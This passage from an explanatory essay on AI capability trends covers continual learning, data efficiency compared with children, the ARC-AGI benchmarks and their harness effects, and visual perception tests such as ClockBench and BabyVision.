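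Byrnes applies the same reasoning to ideas. He predicts that if a developer removed all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, the model could not build on a linear algebra textbook placed in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A network has a fixed number of layers for building these ideas on top of one another, and it has to start again from the bottom for every token it writes. A human student would spend weeks on the book, and the early chapters would change the student's brain before the later ones came up.

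One commenter replied that a model can get past this limit by writing. It can work out what a matrix is, explain the idea in terms it can easily use, and build on that explanation in the next step. Byrnes answered that such notes are just a few more pages of textbook, which the network still has to understand from scratch each time. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought reinforcement learning might teach later ones to write explanations that work.

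Other commenters cited papers in which a frozen network appears to have learned how to learn by watching another program improve. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend spend an hour finding the weak point of a video game monster, then beating it yourself in five minutes. You have learned about the monster without becoming a faster learner. A simple test would be to stop the recording well before the teaching program reached its best score and see whether the imitator went on to overtake it. A commenter who had offered a graph as proof of this conceded, when pressed, that the graph did not show it.

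Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, so his strongest claim is a prediction, and it covers only networks whose weights stay fixed. He expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning, as an algorithm that changes weights. Models that train on their own writing would count as the right kind of algorithm by his standard, but he doubts they could invent useful new concepts that way.

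### Did 2026 solve it?

As of late November 2026, no developer was known to have announced a frontier product that learns by updating its weights during use. The undated forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also reports that no frontier model can do this. However, developers don't publish everything they do, and Douglas's forecast had a few weeks left. He also never defined "satisfying". If learning through notes counts, the gains on EBR-bench modestly support his forecast, but if he meant learning in the weights, it looks likely to fail.

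In late 2025, Patel guessed that the labs would release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He guessed that it would be real progress, but that matching people would take another five to ten years. His view may have changed since. StationLM, a podcast index, lists an August 2026 episode of his called *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*.

Some narrower products come close. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described how it retrained the model that suggests the next edit. It released new versions several times a day, each trained on which suggestions users had just accepted or rejected, and a cycle took about two hours. Ordinary use therefore changes the model's weights, although the company's training software makes the updates, all users share the result, and the model performs only one narrow task. A commenter on Byrnes's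 argument made a similar point about ChatGPT. Viewed as a single product over several years, it has learned from its mistakes, but only at each new release and with its developers' involvement.

Research has therefore made some progress on learning in the weights. There is no documented progress in frontier products, which is consistent with GPT-4 and GPT-5 scoring zero for memory storage.

### How much language a child needs

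BabyLM is a yearly challenge to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Its word limit is based on estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child hears 84 million words by age 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. LLM training data is usually counted in tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 100 million words is about 130 million tokens.

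| Learner | Training text | Approximate words | Multiple of the child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 12 | – | 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion tokens | 11.7 trillion | 117,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

The multiple has risen more than a hundredfold in five years, but the newer models can also do far more than GPT-3, and they know more law, chemistry and Portuguese than any 12-year-old. Data efficiency depends on the skill reached as well as the data used, so the rise alone doesn't show that models have become less efficient. To measure a trend, researchers have to hold either the skill or the data constant.

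The BabyLM challenge fixes the amount of training data at 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one. One of its tests uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Alex Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that some entries in the first edition outscored models trained on trillions of words. The most successful entries used an improved transformer design called LTG-BERT.

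*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), by Michael Hu, Aaron Mueller and colleagues, reports that the best of 31 entries was GPT-BERT, which learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing ones. Trained on 100 million words, it got about 86% of the grammar pairs right, close to the roughly 89% that an individual person gets. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it got about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. A network seems able to learn most of English grammar from a child's supply of words, but very little about what the words describe.

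The second edition also showed that much of the success came from computation, since entries that used more of it tended to score higher. Some of the best early entries had gone through the text hundreds of times, while no child hears every sentence that often. From 2025 the organisers allowed at most ten passes. The tests have also changed between editions, so the winning scores don't give a reliable trend from year to year.

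### Getting more from the same text

Other researchers have asked how much a model can learn from a fixed set of text if computing power is plentiful. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on the same amount of new text. After that, each repetition helps less, until further repetition adds almost nothing.

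Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues got further in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. Large models that see the same text many times tend to memorise it, so the researchers penalised large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. A standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined effect of these changes. A single model an eighth of the size of the whole group could keep 83% of the benefit of averaging. In March 2026, the company Q Labs reported that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on about a billion.

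These are clear improvements in how much data a model needs to reach a given level of skill, and they refute the claim of no progress. Even Bouchard, who listed data efficiency among the problems without progress, has written elsewhere that it has improved over the past decade, though not nearly fast enough to catch up with people. But the experiments used small models and small datasets, and measured success mainly by how well the models predicted text. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain would persist with more data. Most frontier developers no longer publish how much data they use, so it is unknown whether they have achieved anything similar.

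### Saving computation is not saving data

Published estimates of algorithmic progress can't fill this gap, because most of them measure computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. The computation used in training is roughly

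C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens. If a better design reaches the same performance with 5 billion parameters and the same text, it halves the computation and saves no data. If another reaches it with 40 billion parameters and a quarter of the text, it saves three-quarters of the data and no computation.

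One famous gain in compute efficiency came from using more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher with about the same amount of computation. It had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion instead of 280 billion, and trained on more than four times as much text.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic also can't show whether the company's models now need less data to learn. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but many other causes are possible, including better data and more of it.

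Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. On this view, the design of LLMs has changed little in years, while developers have become much better at selecting and writing training text. For example, to build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset released in 2024, Hugging Face had a Llama model grade web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades, and kept only the pages the classifier rated highly. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed about a tenth as many tokens as models trained on older web datasets to reach the same score on a broad exam of academic subjects.

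Better training data can let a model reach the same score with less of it, but that doesn't make the model a more efficient learner. Counting only the final training set also understates how much data the whole process needed. The Llama model that graded the pages had itself trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and another language model, with training data of its own, wrote the lessons for Synapse.

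### Is the comparison with children fair?

Children take in more than words. Yann LeCun has argued that sight alone supplies as much data as an LLM's training text. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through sight. At about 4 bytes a token, Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, half as much.

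Counting bytes makes LLMs look more data-efficient than they are, though. Most of what the eye sends to the brain barely changes from one moment to the next, and blind children learn to speak fluently without it. Adding images has not yet made up for having less text in language models either. In BabyLM's second edition, no entry in the track that combined images with text beat the organisers' baselines. The other senses may explain much of what a child knows about cats and gravity, but they explain less about how a child learns grammar.

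Evolution is harder to account for. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 810 billion bytes at the usual precision, over a thousand times as much. The genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained network, and English is too recent to be encoded in it. But it could hold an excellent learning procedure that evolution found over hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. A newborn would then start with an advantage that a network with random weights lacks.

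If an LLM's training stands in for evolution as well as childhood, it would be fairer to compare a trained model with an adult who is learning something new. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes a test close to this. Google gave the model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but it was clearly worse in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), that most of the benefit in such tests came from the example sentences and little from the grammar explanations. By this measure, the gap in data efficiency was close to zero for one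 task, but LLMs had already learned a great deal about other languages.

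## Solving unfamiliar puzzles

The model that translated Kalamang had hundreds of examples to learn from. In ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, a model typically gets about three examples of a rule and has to apply it to a new case. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. LLMs scored close to zero on it for five years, and in 2024 the organisation behind the tests announced that progress towards AGI had stalled. LLMs have since passed 90% on the first two versions. On the third version, the best score under standard conditions rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months.

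### What the puzzles measure

This small invented puzzle works like the ones in the first version. R is a red square, B is a blue square, and a dot is an empty square.

```
          Example 1      Example 2      Test

Input     R . .          . . R          B . .
          . . R          . . .          . R .
          . . .          . B .          . . B

Output    . . .          . B .          ? ? ?
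          . . .          . . .          ? ? ?
          R . R          . . R          ? ? ?
```

Both examples fit the rule that red squares fall and blue squares rise, so the answer has blue squares in the two top corners and a red one in the middle of the bottom row. The first example alone would also fit a rule that every coloured square falls to the bottom, but the blue square in the second example rises. The second example alone would also fit a rule that turns the grid upside down, but that rule would leave the red square in the middle row of the first example where it was.

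Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, and each has its own rule. Solvers need no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as object persistence and symmetry. Chollet explained this design in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A program can be very good at Go after playing millions of games, but its skill is little guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar game. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he wanted a test that nobody could prepare for. The official scores come from private puzzles. People find most ARC puzzles easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who took the first version.

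### "AGI progress has stalled"

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Other kinds of program did better. The winning program in a 2020 competition scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

In June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed," said the announcement, ARC Prize (2024), which put the best score at 34%. It argued that LLMs memorise patterns of reasoning and cannot produce new reasoning for new situations. It also argued that more scale would not change this, and that AI needed new architectures or algorithms that could learn during the test. At the time, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution respectfully disputed that progress had stalled,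 in an episode with Knoop titled *The ARC Prize*.

In October, Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was "not enough to beat ARC Prize". By then entrants were already getting good results from test-time training, in which a network is briefly trained further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. One entry reached 53.5% with this method. In December, ARC Prize changed its assessment: "We believe AGI progress is no longer stalled. But we still need new ideas."

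Later that month, Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed.

The June statement was partly right. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, reports that LLMs that answer without reasoning first still do poorly on the first version. Training LLMs by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering raised the scores. This was a new idea, which ARC Prize had called for, but it worked on the kind of network that ARC Prize had described as unable to reason, and it arrived within six months of the statement. A forecast for the sixth year based on the previous five years of near-zero scores would have been badly wrong.

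### Three versions, three rises

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. The format was the same, but the puzzles combined several rules or steps, and people needed about 300 seconds for each instead of 30. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure humans could solve them. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters. ARC Prize (2025) considered "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it, the year's main advance.

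| Version | Early LLM score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| First (2019) | 5% (2024) | 75.7% (December 2024), 97.5% (July 2026) |
| Second (March 2025) | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026), 95.0% (September 2026) |
| Third (March 2026) | 0.50% (at release) | 30.16% (July 2026), 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC Prize verified the 92.5%, while the 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 97.5% and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

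ARC Prize designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so it looks for puzzles that current models fail. Scores are low at each release partly because the designers chose puzzles this way. A model that scores well on one version and badly on the next hasn't become worse.

### Games without instructions

The third version replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. Each has several levels, played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. A person might press a key, see a block slide left until it hits a wall, and guess that the block has to reach the square of the same colour. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

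The score for a level is

(actions a typical successful person needed / actions the model needed)²,

and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels carry weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. If a model finishes the first three levels but takes twice as many actions as the person, it gets 25% for each, and its score for the game is 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 10%.

This scoring pushes weak results towards zero. A model that finished the first level of every game, but took 3.65 times as many actions as a person, would score only 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.5% in the paper's April edition, the highest result at release. In March, before the foundation revised the scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Differences between scores this close to zero are weak evidence of which model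 was better.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, concluded from a preview of the games that even good puzzle solvers lacked "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". The best system in that preview scored 12.58%. It was a small non-LLM network that learned which actions changed the screen.

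For a few months, newer LLMs seemed to bear this out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, slightly below Opus 4.6's score at release. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto called 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and noted that extending the line on the chart would put the best models near the top by the end of the year. That projection turned out to be a better guide than the scores, as Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July and Astra 62.7% on 3 September.

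OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the model's results on office, legal and coding work but none on ARC-AGI-3. No later score on the games is known.

### Why Astra got two scores on one day

Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another with the same weights. The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier thinking remained available to the model.

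An LLM reasons privately before each move, and that reasoning disappears unless the harness saves it. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down, so Astra began each move there without the reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the private reasoning from move to move and condense long histories.

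| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The odd dip at low effort may have a similar cause. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have done more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness saves.

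OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the harness, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly, but rules out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark.

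Good evidence supports that distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and was useless in others.

Both of Astra's scores depend on carrying information over between moves, without which the model could hardly play at all. Astra scored 99.9% with the memory its developer designed for it. The 62.7% is better for comparing models because they all play under the same conditions. The rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9%. Still, Astra may have gained partly by writing better notes. ARC Prize describes Astra's notes as unusually precise, with their own shorthand for objects, positions and planned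 moves.

### General adaptability or targeted training

A near-zero score was arguably a poor guide to later scores. On all three versions, LLMs went from 5% or less to more than 60%, and each rise took less time than the last. ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that even models that solved the games would need many more actions than people. On the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

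The other reading is that developers beat each version of the benchmark with training and search aimed at it, and that the models' general ability to adapt has improved much less. The Decoder reported that by the end of 2024, at least seven well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on the benchmark and larger companies had started internal efforts.

Chollet and his colleagues believe that models probably overfitted the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. Keeping the official puzzles private doesn't prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, few puzzles in the same format are truly unfamiliar. The foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence. The prompt contained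 grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model had learned the format, which had been on the internet since 2019, but not how much of the score came from that knowledge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop between versions also fits this reading. It scored 77% on the second version and, shortly afterward, under 1% on the third. A general ability to work out new rules should have carried over better. However, the third version also requires exploration and memory, which the harness made difficult, and its squared scoring makes the two percentages hard to compare.

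The foundation tried to make the third version harder to train for. Only 25 of the games are public, and the other 110 are more difficult and deliberately unlike them. But 55 of those 110 are only semi-private, because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's models. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, warns in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI companies could train on the private games if they leaked.

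Part of the rise can't be the result of targeted training, since OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings. The best available evidence on the rest of the rise comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness it scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models, and improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

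Ning thought this pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on that genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. If so, both readings are partly right, because the model improved at unfamiliar games in general but improved more at the kind its developer could have prepared it for.

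Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated by Astra's shorthand notes. His main question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

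### What would separate the two

How cheaply a system solves a game might indicate whether it understands the game. Astra cost 27 to 37 times as much per game as a human tester, before the testers' bonuses. Its run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games, and the best adapter run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted.

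But a falling cost would be hard to interpret. In December 2024, Chollet put o3's cost at about $20 a puzzle in its cheaper setting, compared with $5 for a person. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could score above 90% on the first two versions for very little money. Models may have become more efficient at working out new rules, or developers may have prepared them more during training, leaving them less to work out. Cost is more informative on a kind of task that no developer has had time to prepare for.

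Such tasks would also be the most direct test. Designers working in secret could write games in a new format that doesn't use coloured grids, then run Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on them once, giving each model the same memory features. People would play the same games for comparison. If Astra's lead over the older models were about as large as on ARC-AGI-3, targeted training could not explain much of it. If the lead nearly vanished, most of the rise since March would have come from targeted training. Witness is a small version of this experiment. A larger one would need many more games, because a single odd result can mislead in either direction.

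## Seeing and basic physical understanding

Some of models' trouble with ARC puzzles may come from seeing the grids rather than working out the rules. Khoja and Hiscott mention an engineer who enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the change. Models that take images also fail at tasks small children do easily, such as following one line through a tangle of others. One large study found that several of the simplest abilities improved little as models grew, which seems to support the claim of no progress here.

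### What infants know

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 12 abilities, which they arranged by the stages in Jean Piaget's theory of child development:

- Infancy: telling where one object ends and another begins, seeing a partly hidden object as one thing, knowing that a hidden object still exists (object permanence), understanding positions in space, and recognising that a thing keeps its size and colour when the view changes.
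- From about seven: intuitive physics, seeing from someone else's viewpoint, knowing that pouring water into a wider glass doesn't change the amount, and understanding that all roses are flowers but not all flowers are roses.
- From about eleven: understanding intentions, mechanical reasoning and using tools.

The test has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. In one type, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question several times with the options in a different order, so that a model couldn't gain by favouring one position. They also tried 11 different prompts. The main text gives 230 as the number of models, but according to the appendix, the researchers ran 231 and dropped 12 that too often gave unusable answers, leaving 219 for the analysis of size. The open models had between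 1 and 110 billion parameters.

For each ability, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' scores against their size, so the slope shows how much larger models gain. The slope was significantly lower for seven of the nine abilities from the first two stages than for the most advanced abilities. The exceptions were the constancy of size and colour and the roses-and-flowers kind of reasoning. The line for seeing from another viewpoint sloped downward. The researchers plot the slopes but don't give their values in the text, and they report no equivalence test. Their results therefore show that larger models gained less on these seven abilities than on the most advanced ones, but not that they gained nothing.

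The evidence for a decline in viewpoint-taking is weaker than it looks. Many models scored 25% to 35%, about what guessing gives on questions with three or four options, so any effect of size would be hard to detect. In the paper's table of scores for selected models, seven open models score 55% to 83% on viewpoint and only 24% to 35% on intentions, while every other model does much better on intentions than on viewpoint. The difference may be real, or someone may have mixed up the columns.

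The same table allows a comparison over time, since it includes three OpenAI models released between late 2023 and December 2024.

| Ability | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 48.9% | 52.9% | 57.0% | 88.1% |
| Another's viewpoint | 43.1% | 43.1% | 55.2% | 92.0% |
| Intuitive physics | 63.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% | 91.5% |
| Using tools | 98.8% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
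| Average of all 12 | 65.2% | 69.3% | 74.9% | 87.0% |

The 8-point gain in object permanence could be chance, because there were little more than 100 questions per ability, but the 10-point gain in the average is too large for that. Anthropic's models didn't improve in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 61.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later, averaged 61.4%. Both got about 32% on object permanence. The human average is slightly uncertain, because the gaps the paper quotes between models and people imply about 91%.

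In the study, larger models showed weak gains in several basic abilities, and results over about a year were a mix of gains and no change. Average accuracy rose by more than 6% when the researchers added a short description of the concept behind the question, which suggests that the models had some relevant knowledge they weren't using.

### A bridge that really narrows

A model can also answer these questions correctly without examining the image. For example, the far end of a long bridge looks narrower in a photograph, and a model that has read about perspective can answer that the width is constant. Li and colleagues checked for this by altering 45 of their images so that the correct answer to the same question reversed. In the altered photograph, the bridge really does get narrower, but GPT-4o still explained the narrowing as an illusion.

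Li and colleagues counted a model as having the knowledge if it answered both versions correctly. If it got only the original right, it was probably using a shortcut. Most models scored above chance on both sets but below people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Li and colleagues report that vulnerability to the altered images didn't follow size in any simple way. The models that relied on shortcuts included GPT-4o and many small, weak models. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that larger models become more reliant on shortcuts or keep their deficits. With 45 pairs, a model's score on either set is uncertain by about 14 percentage points each way, so the check gives much better evidence that shortcuts exist than it does of a trend with size.

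Similar shortcuts affect ordinary vision tests too. Models can score 42.9% on MMMU, a widely used set of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images, because the wording of the question and the answer options are often enough. A newer model with more knowledge would score higher on such questions even if its vision hadn't improved.

### From pixels to words

A typical model cuts an image into small squares, often 14 pixels on a side. A network called a vision encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that also reflects the squares around it. Another step converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, often merging neighbouring squares to shorten the input. An image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares, and merging each group of four leaves 256 tokens, which the language model processes along with the question.

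Fine detail can disappear at several points. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked models whether two circles touched or overlapped. In their smallest images, the narrowest gap between the circles was under 3 pixels, a fraction of one of the squares the encoder divides an image into. Detail can also be lost because most encoders process the image before the model takes the question into account. The encoder has to produce one description that will do for any question, whereas a person asked about the gap would look at it.

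The researchers expected the encoder to be the weak point, and tested this by training a very simple classifier on its output. In two small open models, the classifier identified whether the circles touched, and how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoder had kept the detail, but the language model was failing to use it. This may not hold for larger models, and a classifier trained for one question has an easier task than a language model that must answer any question. Still, the result suggests that developers could improve simple vision a good deal without better encoders.

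In a related explanation, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabyVision* that models turn shapes into verbal descriptions and reason from those. In a puzzle about which piece fits a gap, Google's Gemini 3 Pro described one piece as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck", and chose the wrong piece. A person would compare the outlines directly. When the model has to follow one line that crosses others, it writes directions such as left, down and up, and switches to the wrong line at a crossing.

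Putting shapes into words isn't the whole problem, because models that answer by drawing also do badly. Chen and colleagues gave 280 of their tasks to image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved a maze, though the scoring differs from that of the main test, so the percentages aren't comparable. Supplying the words does help in some cases. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get a description of each puzzle instead of the picture.

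### Crossings, clocks and children's puzzles

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues collected seven simple tasks in a test called BlindTest. Besides judging the two circles, models had to count line crossings, name a circled letter in a word, count overlapping shapes, and follow coloured paths on a subway map. The four leading models of 2024 averaged 58%, where guessing would give 24%. Many models got close to 100% on simplified versions in which the shapes or letters were further apart. The researchers expected people to score 100% but didn't test any.

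The paper's results include a steep rise, although its title suggests a fixed defect. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 45.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than four months later, averaged 77.8%. The score for counting overlapping pentagons rose from 1.9% to 77.7%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than ordinary ones, so longer reasoning didn't cause the improvement. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (March 2026) still included the test because its plain shapes offer no clues from context. No scores are known for the newest frontier models, so the test is good evidence of progress in 2024 but provides no evidence about later years.

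Alek Safar's ClockBench tests whether models can read 180 analogue clocks and recognise any that show an impossible time. In follow-up questions, models have to add an interval, turn a hand or convert the time to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that when the benchmark appeared in September 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%, while people scored 89.1%. Once a model had read the time correctly, it nearly always got the follow-up questions right, so the difficulty was in reading the clock.

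A later version of the leaderboard, on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9% instead, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be mixed. In the later version, people score 90.7%, and successive models from the same developers compare as follows.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 5.0% | GPT-5 High: 11.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 18.9% | Gemini 3 Pro: 28.9% |
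| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 6.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 7.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-VL 72B: 6.1% | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct: 39.4% |

Anthropic's gain was two clocks out of 180, which is no evidence of improvement. Someone who tested only Anthropic's models could have reported a flat result, while Alibaba's models improved more than sixfold. Reasoning at length seems to have lowered scores. The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons first got 14.4%, and GPT-5 Chat, which answers quickly, got 32.8%, about three times GPT-5 High's score.

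*AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's AI Index, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High had the best score by April 2026, at 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. These scores may come from another version of the benchmark, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score changed by less than 6 points between earlier versions, while GPT-5.4 High scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-5 High. Claude Opus 4.6 came last in the comparison. Some developers' models are therefore improving quickly at reading clocks, but they remain far below the human level.

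Safar suggests that the scores are low partly because rare clock designs seldom appear in training data. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Time to Get It Right* that models also struggle with clocks in real-world scenes. Further training on photographs of clocks that people had labelled improved the models' accuracy substantially. If ordinary training can fix much of the problem, it is due more to lack of practice than to a missing mechanism. But a model trained on clocks may still be unable to read an unfamiliar dial on a machine.

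BabyVision is harder to pass by learning one skill, because it covers 22 types of task. Chen and colleagues took these types from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development. The 388 questions involve finding small differences, following lines, imagining objects in three dimensions and completing patterns. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%.

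The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but about 20 points worse than the six-year-olds. The age comparison is only approximate, because 20 points on this test is four questions and all the children came from one school.

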